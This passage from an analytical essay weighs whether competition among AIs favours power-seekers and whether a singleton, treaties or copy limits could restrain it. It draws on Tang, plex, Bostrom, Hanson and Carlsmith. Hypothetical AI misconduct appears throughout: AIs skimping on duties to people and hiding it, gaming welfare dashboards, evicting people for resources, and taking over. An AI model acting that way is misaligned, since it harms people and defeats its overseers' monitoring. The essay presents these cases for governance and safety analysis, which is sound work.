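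This challenges premise 1. A translation service devotes no resources to gaining power, so if all AI consisted of such services, selection would have no power-seekers to favour. But customers also want things that take many services and many months to produce, such as a profitable company. Someone can supply that by connecting the services to a planner that pursues profit, and the planner would be an agent even if none of the services was. The challenge therefore succeeds only if people also have a market incentive to keep planners bounded.

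### Local stewards

In *⿻ Plurality & 6pack.care*, Audrey Tang, Taiwan's ambassador-at-large for cyberspace governance and former digital minister, warns that AI may become thousands of times faster than people and will, by default, tend them as a gardener tends a garden. She would prefer many bounded AIs, each the steward of one local community. She calls these stewards kamis, after the spirits that watch over particular places in Japanese tradition. A fishing village's kami might share out the catch and settle disputes over moorings, but it would not need the next village's boats.

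plex and Tang discussed the idea in a published dialogue. Tang wants people to begin by gaining control of present-day systems, such as the programs that choose what they see on social media. Communities could use the improved systems to coordinate better, and only then build kamis. If they found that the next step was too dangerous, they would be organised well enough to stop. Moral questions, she argues, are much easier to settle for one community than for the whole world, and communities can settle what remains at the next level up. plex worries that decisions which look good in every community could still add up to a disaster, as cancer does in a body.

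Tang also hopes that people and AIs will become parts of the same larger beings. Biologists call the merging of organisms into a new kind of organism symbiogenesis. For example, the mitochondria that supply our cells with energy descend from bacteria that once lived independently. An AI that had merged with a community would not neglect its people, just as a cell would not starve its mitochondria, so premise 3 would be false of caring for people. In another conversation, Tang uses the historian Yuval Noah Harari's example of wheat, which in a sense domesticated the farmers who grew it, to suggest that a slow partner can shape a fast one.

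plex expects people in such a partnership to become "an unnecessary appendage", since the merged beings that consult them less will win. The biology gives some support to this fear. Human mitochondria have kept only 37 genes, having lost or handed over the rest, and at least one single-celled organism has lost its mitochondria altogether after acquiring other genes that did their essential work. Farmers likewise tended wheat because they needed to eat. Both examples show that a weak partner can do well for a very long time, but only while the strong one needs it.

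### Shields that beat swords

Tang's plan also includes d/acc, a programme, associated with the software developer Vitalik Buterin, to speed up technology that favours defence, decentralisation and democracy. If a small community can defend itself with few resources against a much stronger attacker, power is less useful for gaining more power, which weakens premise 2. A failed attack also leaves the attacker with fewer resources.

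When Shapira and Tang debated the risk of human extinction, Tang gave an example from Taiwan of defenders' tools improving as scammers' tools do. In 2024, fake videos of Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, were persuading people there to invest in frauds. People now report new kinds of scam, while an AI system recognises the familiar ones, asks the celebrity whether the video is real and has the fakes removed.

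According to Tang, however, fake advertisements of this kind disappeared from Facebook and YouTube in Taiwan after a new law, and most scammers give up when they have to prove their identity to the site. The government was much stronger than the scammers, so the case shows that AI can help an authority enforce rules, but not that communities can hold off an AI stronger than they are. Liron Shapira, the interviewer, had made a similar objection to Buterin's programme, saying that a hard hat will not protect an island from a nuclear war.

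### The cheapest possible garden

Tang and plex discussed their disagreement using the Culture novels of Iain M. Banks, in which immensely intelligent machines called Minds run spaceships and look after the people on board. plex likes this future but thinks it works because the Minds share values and would unite against any Mind that did something repulsive, which makes them a kind of singleton. If each Mind pursued only its own interests, those that devoted fewer resources to people would slowly outgrow the others.

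plex argued that a rule requiring every ship to carry 100,000 conscious human beings would not solve this, because each Mind would meet it with as few resources as possible. Tang compared this to someone who has to keep a garden and makes do with a small plot, perhaps partly plastic. plex replied that the other Minds would notice the plastic, but that without a common authority nobody would punish its use. Tang accepted much of this, and said that a well-run community could still lose to an outsider that had put nothing into its garden if nobody could punish the outsider.

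If Minds are free to choose how much they spend on people, those that spend less may take over very slowly. When one Mind spends 1 per cent of its income on people and another spends 0.1 per cent, the thriftier one needs about 5,100 years, at returns of 10 per cent, to go from half of their combined resources to 99 per cent. An enforced minimum would stop this, because it would cost every Mind the same. But people would then get only what the rule specified, and nobody knows how to write down everything that makes a life worth living.

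### Cheating by a tenth

Any such rule also needs somebody to detect violations. plex points out that AIs can cheat a little as well as a lot, and that hiding how much they cheat is much easier than discovering it.

Suppose fulfilling a duty to people takes 1 unit of each AI's resources a year, and an AI caught neglecting it loses 3 units. An AI that abandons the duty saves 1 unit but has a 90 per cent chance of being caught, so its expected loss is 2.7. An AI that skimps by a tenth saves 0.1 and has, say, a 1 per cent chance of being caught, so its expected loss is only 0.03. If every AI then skimps by a tenth, the lower standard becomes normal and the next small cut is just as hard to detect. Penalties ten times as large would deter these small cuts, but they would also make every false accusation ruinous.

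Tang suggested public dashboards that show what people want and how they are faring, for example by tracking how polarised a region has become, so that AIs could no longer profit from the difference between what people want and what they get. plex thought that good dashboards might help for a while, but that a sufficiently capable AI would learn to keep the figures looking good while people's lives got worse. Since capabilities are growing exponentially, the extra safety might not last long.

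### Does steerable AI earn more?

plex's most general objection is that "boundedness is an unstable property". A capable AI with some say over its own development will tend to think more clearly and gain more influence. And when one version helps to build the next, it may accidentally leave out whatever made it friendly. In terms of premise 4, bounded systems would keep producing a few unbounded successors, and if those grew faster they would take over.

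plex offers this as an expectation, without a proof. It is most plausible for a kami that designs its own successors. A village that replaced its kami with a freshly tested copy every year would have much less to fear, though its neighbours' kamis might improve faster.

Much therefore depends on whether unbounded systems grow faster. Tang thinks steerable, bounded systems can offer better returns, and that once everybody knows this, building an unbounded one will seem as irresponsible as making the gases that damaged the ozone layer. She points out that most AI that earns money today has to be steerable. If she is right, premise 3 is false where it matters most. plex expects the opposite, because many owners would happily tell an AI to build them a billion-dollar company and leave the details to it.

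Both could be right, depending on who bears the losses. Suppose that bounded agents earn their owners 10 per cent a year, while unbounded agents earn 13 per cent but 4 per cent of them ruin their owners each year. Capital invested in unbounded agents then grows by about 8.5 per cent a year, more slowly than capital in bounded ones. If only 2 per cent ruin their owners each year, it grows by 10.7 per cent, which is faster. If the damage falls entirely on other people, it grows by the full 13 per cent. Companies' choice of cheap, adaptable Chinese models supports Tang's view to the extent that they wanted control, but they gave less weight to dangers to others.

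Tang replies that enough large players could agree to police owners who take the risk anyway. She thinks this would be almost trivial if defence had the advantage. plex thinks a single large defector could be enough to make this fail, and still expects that a stable world of powerful AIs would need a theory of alignment that holds at any level of capability. But plex called Tang's work on coordination one of the most useful approaches to the problem.

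### Partners with little to offer

Checks between AIs would help people only if the AIs had reasons to include people. Nowak notes that direct reciprocity requires both parties to be able to help each other. In *Social dilemmas among unequals*, Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues calculate how unequal the parties can be and still cooperate.

In their model, players receive an income every round and can pay into a common fund. With two players, the fund multiplies each contribution by 1.6, for example, and then splits the total equally. A player who contributes 1 gets 0.8 back, and so saves 0.2 by keeping it. What deters the player from doing this is the loss of the partner's future contributions, each unit of which was worth 0.8. Full cooperation is possible only if

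0.8 × δ × (partner's income) ≥ 0.2 × (own income),

where δ is the probability of another round. Even if the game is certain to continue, the richer player can have at most four times the income of the poorer one. Beyond that, the poorer player has too little to withhold.

Some inequality can help cooperation when the players' skills differ. If the fund multiplies an AI's contributions by 1.9 and a person's by 1.3, the AI can have up to thirteen times the person's income before cooperation becomes impossible. In an online experiment, richer players who were also more productive mostly contributed the same share of their income as their partners, so they gave three times as much. But an AI with a thousand times a person's income would be far outside these limits. Hilbe told Nautilus that the team's most robust result was that too much inequality is harmful.

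AIs that could choose their partners might also drop people in favour of other AIs. *Inequality and cooperation in social networks* (2022) reports an experiment with 1,080 participants in which people made greater sacrifices to cooperate with wealthier partners and tended to seek them out.

Economists would rightly object that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because each can specialise in what it does *relatively* well. But an AI can also gain by taking what people own. Suppose that a family lives on an acre of land and sells an AI services worth 10 units a year, while the AI could earn 1,000 a year from solar panels on the same acre. The AI would gain more by evicting the family than by trading with them, unless eviction would cost it more than the land is worth to it.

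Hanson argues that the law could deter AIs from robbing people. When AIs are vastly more capable than people, he writes, people will be like pensioners who have moved to a foreign country. They will have few skills to sell, but they can live comfortably on what they own if the inhabitants respect property. He expects AIs to need property law to keep the peace among themselves, and if the same law covers people, an AI that robbed a person would threaten every other AI's property. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson adds that older generations could pay younger ones to remain loyal to them in particular ways, which he considers much more workable than proving that every future AI will have good values.

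A reader of that essay pointed out that property is only a convention, and conventions can be selective. Slave-owning societies strictly enforced contracts between free people while treating others as property. Salib describes a similar division in present law, which protects the company that owns an AI but gives the AI no standing to complain. A society of AIs could make an equally clear division, protecting the property of AIs but not of people, so that an AI could take people's property without fearing for its own.

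## Could competition be restrained, and at what cost?

People could keep their property among much stronger AIs if somebody able to defeat any of those AIs enforced a law that covered everyone. Premise 5 would then be false, because the enforcer could stop any winner from growing further. But an enforcer that strong might abuse its position, and nobody could restrain it.

Such an enforcer would be a singleton, a single decision-making order at the top level. According to Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, it would control such things as taxes and the division of territory. A world dictatorship would qualify, and so would a democratic world republic or a friendly superintelligent machine that people hardly noticed from day to day. Even a moral code could qualify if it required its followers to favour one another and had enough followers that everyone else would gain by joining. Each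 of these could solve coordination problems for the whole world.

### Why local restraint fails

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) considers two remedies if competition were slowly eliminating "eudaemonic" agents, which are conscious and enjoy things like friendship, art and games for their own sake. People could stop ruthless variants from arising, which would make premise 1 false, or they could change which traits succeed.

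Preventing new ruthless types of agent from appearing is not enough. Even agents that copy themselves perfectly change when they learn, gain new abilities or combine their skills in new ways, and nobody could rule out every bad result without banning all experiments. Some people alive today would also gladly make thousands of copies of themselves and give up all leisure to get ahead, if the technology existed. They and their copies would multiply even if no new ruthless type appeared.

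The remaining option is to change which traits succeed. Bostrom prefers taxes and subsidies to a ban because they let the economy keep using ruthless efficiency where it is most productive. In the two-fund example, A grows by 10 per cent a year and B, which supports hospitals, by 8. If the two are equally large, a government can take one percentage point from A each year and give it to B, so that both grow by 9 per cent and neither gains on the other. If B holds only a tenth of the capital, a tax of 0.2 points on A is enough to equalise their growth.

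But if a neighbouring country has only funds like A and no such tax, it grows by 10 per cent while the first country grows by 9, and over some centuries the neighbour becomes dominant. Selection then acts on countries instead of funds. Bostrom adds that a country which foresaw this might abandon its hospitals long before it fell behind. He concludes that only a singleton can control evolution, because it has no outside competitors.

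A way of life may need a subsidy even if the people who value it could pay for it themselves. Stronger agents may rob them, and their descendants may want other things. There is also a free-rider problem. Suppose a million people would each be willing to pay $1,000 to ensure that conscious life continues, and only $100 from each is needed. One person's $100 improves the odds by perhaps a millionth, which is worth a tenth of a cent to that person. So everybody keeps the money, though each would have been $900 better off if all had paid.

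Bostrom counts a stable alliance of leading powers as a singleton, so the claim that only a singleton could restrain competition is less demanding than it sounds. The alliance could remove the neighbour's advantage without governing it, provided that exclusion from the alliance's markets lowered the neighbour's growth by more than one percentage point a year. The alliance would need enough trade for exclusion to have that effect, and enough strength to survive if the neighbour responded by attacking.

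Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. People once lived in small bands and now have states and international organisations, and two world wars each led to an attempt at a limited form of world government. The trend towards larger political units has not been steady. Since 1945 the European empires have broken up, and the United Nations has grown from 51 members to 193. Surveillance and reliable lie detection would make a singleton easier to build, while encryption might make it harder. A company or country with a long enough lead in AI could also form one without anyone else's agreement.

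### How long could it last?

plex thinks that an "aligned sovereign", a supremely powerful AI on humanity's side, could be *metastable*. A ball in a hollow on a hillside is metastable, because it stays put until something knocks it over the rim. Only the valley floor is fully stable, and for plex the valley floor is Pythia, the intelligence that values nothing but its own growth.

An order that restrains competition could be very stable. To have a 99 per cent chance of lasting a billion years, it must keep its risk of collapse below about one in a hundred billion per year. Error-checking can achieve rates this low surprisingly easily. Suppose each stored copy of the order's goals has a one in a thousand chance of being corrupted in a given year, and the order repairs its copies every year by majority vote. The chance that most copies are corrupted in a given year is about three in a million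 with three copies, and about one in eight trillion with nine.

This calculation assumes that the copies fail independently. If all nine hear the same persuasive but mistaken argument, they may change together, and the vote will not reveal the change. An order that never learned anything would avoid this danger, but as Carlsmith points out, people would not want a world in which nothing changes. Bostrom suggests "safety pacts" for agents that want to improve themselves. Before the change, an agent gives someone it trusts, perhaps a copy of itself, the power to undo the change if the earlier self would not have approved. That seems sensible for small changes, but after a large one, the old copy may no longer understand what it is judging, and the new agent may be clever enough to persuade it not to undo the change.

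In conversation with Tang, plex called the general difficulty the "tiling problem", in which each version of a self-improving system has to build a successor that is safe and will also build safe successors. Nobody has solved it for powerful AI. Roman Yampolskiy and other computer scientists have proved theorems about the limits of verifying and controlling advanced AI, which seem to make the problem harder. plex answers that most of these theorems concern arbitrarily powerful systems or programs in general. For instance, no method can determine for every possible program whether it will ever stop running, but it is easy to prove that many particular programs will stop. Similarly, the theorems might not apply to a sovereign that its designers chose because it was unusually easy to inspect.

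The order would also have to control its own parts. Selection can happen at every level of an organisation, and Carlsmith wonders whether a stable order would have to suppress it everywhere, or what that would mean. Imagine a world government whose departments are AI systems. If a department can use its budget to lobby for a larger one, the departments that lobby hardest will grow, and premises 1 to 4 may hold inside the government. A fixed formula for budgets would prevent this, because departments could no longer use their influence to gain more. The police are harder to control. They need more force than anyone they might have to stop, so a power-seeker who gained control of them would not have to outgrow anyone.

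Distance adds another problem if the order spreads into space, because a colony a thousand light years away cannot wait for instructions. Bostrom proposes building a desire to obey the basic laws into every settler, and requiring by law that checks on new settlers get stricter as technology improves. If the chance of a rebel colony is one in a thousand in the first generation and halves with each later generation, the total chance never reaches one in five hundred. This works only if the number of colonies doesn't grow faster than the checks improve. A singleton could wait until its checks were good enough before sending anyone.

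A civilisation that restrained competition might still meet aliens who had never restrained themselves. When an audience member raised this, Carlsmith agreed that a restrained civilisation would probably lose to fully developed power-maximisers, or at least waste a lot of resources arming against them. He guesses that life is so rare that nobody else is within reach.

### Limits on copying

A less ambitious restraint would control only how AI systems multiply. Bostrom explains why such control matters even if nobody is ruthless. Average incomes have risen for two centuries because economies have grown faster than populations, and populations grow slowly because people want few children and take years to raise them. Neither limit applies to software. If the economy doubled every year while the number of AI agents doubled every week, after a year there would be 4.5 quadrillion times as many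 agents but only twice as much income. A government that guaranteed each agent a minimum income would soon go bankrupt. Without limits on copying, incomes would fall until agents could barely afford to run, and an agent that spent anything on other aims could not survive.

A government could require a licence for every running copy and issue a fixed number. If half the licences belonged to agents like A and half to agents like B, and nobody could trade them, their shares would stay equal however fast A's other wealth grew. If licences were for sale, A would gradually buy B's. So a limit on the total number of copies prevents the fall in incomes, but stopping the takeover requires a limit on how many licences any one family of agents can hold.

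Enforcement would be easiest for the largest systems, which need thousands of specialised chips that inspectors could count. It would be hardest for models whose weights anyone can download, and each improvement in efficiency would let the same chips run more copies. The scheme would also restrain only one route to power. Carlsmith lists others that an order might have to limit, including space settlement, technical progress and weapons build-up.

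### What the ozone treaty shows

In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to reduce production of chlorofluorocarbons, gases that destroy the ozone layer and were sold under names such as Freon. Tang and plex disagree about whether something similar could work for AI. Tang asked why people stopped manufacturing Freon if they will always build whatever earns most.

plex replied that manufacturers had reasonably good replacements, so stopping cost them little, and that the public pressure was strong. People can restrict something mildly profitable, but plex knows of no case in which they held back a technology anywhere near as important to economies and armies as AI. Tang answered that no perfect replacements were waiting on the shelf. Governments set a firm deadline, and this forced companies to invest in alternatives that were known but undeveloped. Only later did the alternatives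 become affordable on a large scale. She thinks AI is at a similar point, with people beginning to recognise that addictive AI damages relationships and communities, and with better systems at hand but not yet ready to replace it everywhere.

The history partly supports both views. As Tang says, governments made commitments before cheap replacements existed, but the 1987 Montreal Protocol committed rich countries only to halving their consumption of the main CFCs by 1998. Governments agreed on a complete phase-out in 1990, when chemical companies were already investing in substitutes.

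The comparison with the Montreal Protocol has another weakness. Refrigerators with a new gas keep food just as cold, so once a factory had changed over, it had little reason to change back. If plex is right, the limits that make a bounded AI safe also make it less profitable, so developers would keep being tempted to cheat. An AI treaty would have to be permanent and strictly enforced, whereas the Montreal Protocol mostly had to get industry through a transition. If Tang is right that steerable systems can earn more in the end, an AI treaty would also only have to get industry through a transition.

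Cheating on the ozone treaty is also hard to hide for long. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas were rising again, and other scientists used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell. Training an AI leaves no similar trace in the air, though a very large data centre is hard to conceal. The treaty also restricted trade in the gases with countries that had not joined, which gave them a reason to join. An AI treaty could do the same, for example by denying chips to countries that stay out.

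### The rules in late 2026

No existing rule comes close to such a treaty. In September 2026 six American companies, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord on AI safety at the White House. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026), the one-page document states no consequences for a company that ignores it.

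The accord originally had no dates. In December the companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form internal safety teams, hire external auditors and announce how they would introduce technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the controls should monitor whether models get into computer systems in unexpected ways. The companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the end of January. But Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

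The accord sets no penalty large enough to outweigh power-seekers' growth advantage, so even perfect auditing would not directly slow anyone, although customers or investors might react to a bad report. It also doesn't limit how large a company or its AI may grow. Companies that take it seriously take on a burden that others avoid, and the Chinese developers of open-weight models have not signed. It may be most useful as practice at detecting violations, which a government must be able to do before it can punish them. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to give the accord legal force.

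Two international efforts in November 2026 have wider aims but even less force. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents. According to The Next Web, it contains no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Al Jazeera reports that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, asked countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year. This is only a request so far, but it is closest to what Bostrom's argument implies is needed because it addresses every country.

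### One basket

A rule strong enough to restrain competition would carry dangers of its own. Bostrom warns that with a singleton, "All the eggs are in one basket." Suppose that each of ten independent states has a one in ten chance of becoming a lasting tyranny. The chance that all ten do is one in ten billion, while a singleton with the same weakness has a one in ten chance of putting everyone under tyranny. The average number of victims is the same, but with ten states there is almost always somewhere to flee to.

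Rivals also help to correct a bad state. It may fall behind and have to reform, its people may leave, or its neighbours may invade it or show its citizens that life could be better. A bad singleton would face none of these pressures, and with good enough surveillance and control over people's minds, it might last for ever. The techniques that would protect a good order from drift would also protect a cruel one, so making a singleton more stable makes a mistake at its founding more harmful.

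An order can also fail by being dull and incompetent. Carlsmith compares such an order to the guilds and monopolies that kept newcomers out of a trade. An order that has to stop dangerous competitors before they become strong has an incentive to stop anything new, since it cannot tell in advance which newcomers are dangerous. Carlsmith illustrates this with Cronus, the Greek god who swallowed his children because of a prophecy that one of them would overthrow him.

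Bostrom thinks a singleton could avoid much of this by doing very little. It could allow experiments and step in only when one turned out badly, and it might preserve many different societies within its borders. It could also leave most ruthless agents alone, since many would be useful to everyone else. A listener at Carlsmith's talk similarly proposed permitting every kind of value except the locust-like ones. Carlsmith agreed that the problem becomes easier if the list of dangerous values is short, but he is not sure it is short.

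Even a minimal order needs enough strength in reserve to stop any dangerous competitor. It also has to detect that competitor in time, so its inspectors must be able to look almost anywhere. People would be relying on it not to use these powers for anything else.

### What would competition leave?

Whether these risks are worth taking depends on how bad the alternative is. Bostrom imagines a future in which people have moved their minds into computers and can rent mental abilities from specialists instead of keeping their own. They rent a module for arithmetic, then others for language, managing their affairs and deciding what to do with their lives. Those who keep all their own abilities gradually lose ground. In the end, modules trade with one another in a very rich and complex economy, with "nobody there to benefit from it".

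He is not troubled by the idea of machines replacing human bodies, since a conscious mind made of silicon would matter as much as one made of neurons. He also admits that the story may be wrong about efficiency. An arithmetic module might work well only with a language module fitted to it, in which case the most competitive unit would still be a whole mind much like ours.

Carlsmith raises the more hopeful possibility that consciousness is hard to get rid of because it comes with any intelligent agent that can represent itself and the world around it. Even a locust-like civilisation would need a great deal of intelligence to design spacecraft and solve new problems as it spread across galaxies, so it might also contain a great deal of conscious experience. But Bostrom's example of a large corporation counts against this. A corporation keeps detailed accounts of itself, forecasts its markets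 and plans years ahead, yet hardly anybody thinks it feels anything beyond what its staff feel.

Even if the winners were conscious, they might not enjoy their lives. Bostrom describes a second future in which workers do only repetitive tasks to improve "the eighth decimal" of some measure of output. People play, joke and fall in love because such behaviour helped their ancestors, but it may stop being useful.

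Beauty might be useful as a signal. A peacock's enormous tail is a sign of health because only a healthy bird can grow one, and Bostrom considers whether advanced beings might keep music or humour for a similar reason. He doubts it, because much animal display is about attracting mates, and programs that copy themselves have no mates to attract. They could also prove their qualities with fewer resources by letting an auditor inspect them, just as a loan applicant shows a bank their accounts. Nor do wasteful signals have to be beautiful. Kwakiutl chiefs, on the Pacific coast of North America, displayed their rank by publicly destroying vast amounts of their own wealth.

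Efficient design may sometimes also be beautiful. Carlsmith agrees that gazelles are an example, but he sees less beauty in missiles and factories. He is also cautious about love and friendship, because the usefulness of cooperation doesn't give anyone a reason to be kind to the weak.

Carlsmith's general worry is that a process that pushes very hard for one thing will preserve a different thing only as far as it helps. Markets don't remove this worry, because they give buyers what they want in proportion to their money. A company that wanted only staples and another that wanted only paperclips could both gain from trade in a world with no conscious beings. Yet Carlsmith does not assume that the result would be uniform or worthless. A shark beats a gorilla in water and loses to it on land, so there may be no single best competitor, and the future might look more like an ecosystem that keeps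 changing. People who are glad that nature exists, despite its cruelty, might also be glad of such a future.

### Those who welcome it

Land welcomes the end of human control, and some members of the accelerationist movement, which wants to speed up technology, have taken up his ideas. Carlsmith distinguishes them from the movement's more ordinary members, most of whom believe that growth is good, the danger is small and free enterprise will lead to plenty of conscious, flourishing life. These members want much the same things as Bostrom but disagree with him about the facts, so better evidence about consciousness or the effects of competition could settle the dispute.

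A few people seem to admire whatever wins because it wins. Carlsmith asks whether they would still admire a winner that put people in camps, or a mindless blight that ate their mothers. Bostrom makes the same point with a plague that kills every mammal. The germs would have proved fitter, but nobody would call the result good. Carlsmith replies to those who say they are siding with the universe's tendency that the universe tends eventually towards empty space and random noise, and will get there whether or not anyone helps.

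The priest and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin held a gentler version of the view. He thought evolution leads through ever greater complexity and consciousness to a final union with God, which he called the Omega Point. If he were right, power and goodness would converge without anyone restraining competition. Carlsmith, who disliked Teilhard's book, recalls that Teilhard dismissed the danger of an asteroid strike because it would spoil the story.

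Land seems to prize intelligence more than victory. In answer to a question, Carlsmith mentioned Land's "will to think", the idea that a mind left to itself will go on thinking and learning without limit. Carlsmith finds this more interesting than the worship of strength, since many people value knowledge for its own sake. But people also care about things other than the growth of knowledge, and a competitor would pursue only the knowledge that helped it compete.

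### Which risk to take

Alexander describes a choice between Moloch and Stalin. He argues that people fall into every competitive trap without a central authority, but risk a dictator with one. He admits that the problem is hard but ends by calling for a "Gardener over the entire universe", which Carlsmith reads as accepting a substantial risk of Stalin. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky accepts a similar risk when he argues that somebody must use AI to stop everyone else from building a version that kills humanity. To illustrate the power this would take, he gives the example of destroying all the world's graphics chips, though he does not advocate doing so. Anyone with that much power could also use it for many other purposes.

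People fear an AI that wants to control everything, and the proposed remedy is for people, or an AI on their side, to control everything first. Carlsmith notes that, on this view, the hostile AI is at fault only for wanting the wrong things, and no longer for seeking power. That may be correct, but most traditions of good government rest on distrust of anyone who seeks that much power, whatever their intentions.

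Put crudely, let a good order be worth 100, an unrestrained future *u* and a bad order *t*, and let *p* be the chance that an attempt at restraint produces a good order and not a bad one. Restraint is then the better bet if

100p + (1 − p)t > u.

Suppose *p* is 0.6 and *t*, the value of a bad order, is zero. The attempt is then worth 60. If competition would lead to Bostrom's empty world, *u* is about zero and restraint is clearly better. If Greenblatt is right that free competition with locusts would lose only a fifth of the future's value, *u* is 80 and the attempt is a mistake. If a bad order would be as bad as a good one is good, *t* is −100 and the attempt is worth only 20.

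Nobody knows these numbers, and *p* depends heavily on who builds the order and how. Carlsmith concludes that the best futures would probably need a good deal of restraint, at least on locust-like values, despite the dangers. He also thinks that a world of competing power-maximisers might be acceptable, which is a reason to limit what we sacrifice to prevent it. Reversible measures, such as audits, limits on copying and treaties with an expiry date, give less protection against competition than permanent ones, but they let people correct mistakes. They are most attractive if selection is slow, because a treaty that took ten years to negotiate would come too late if one competitor could win within a few.
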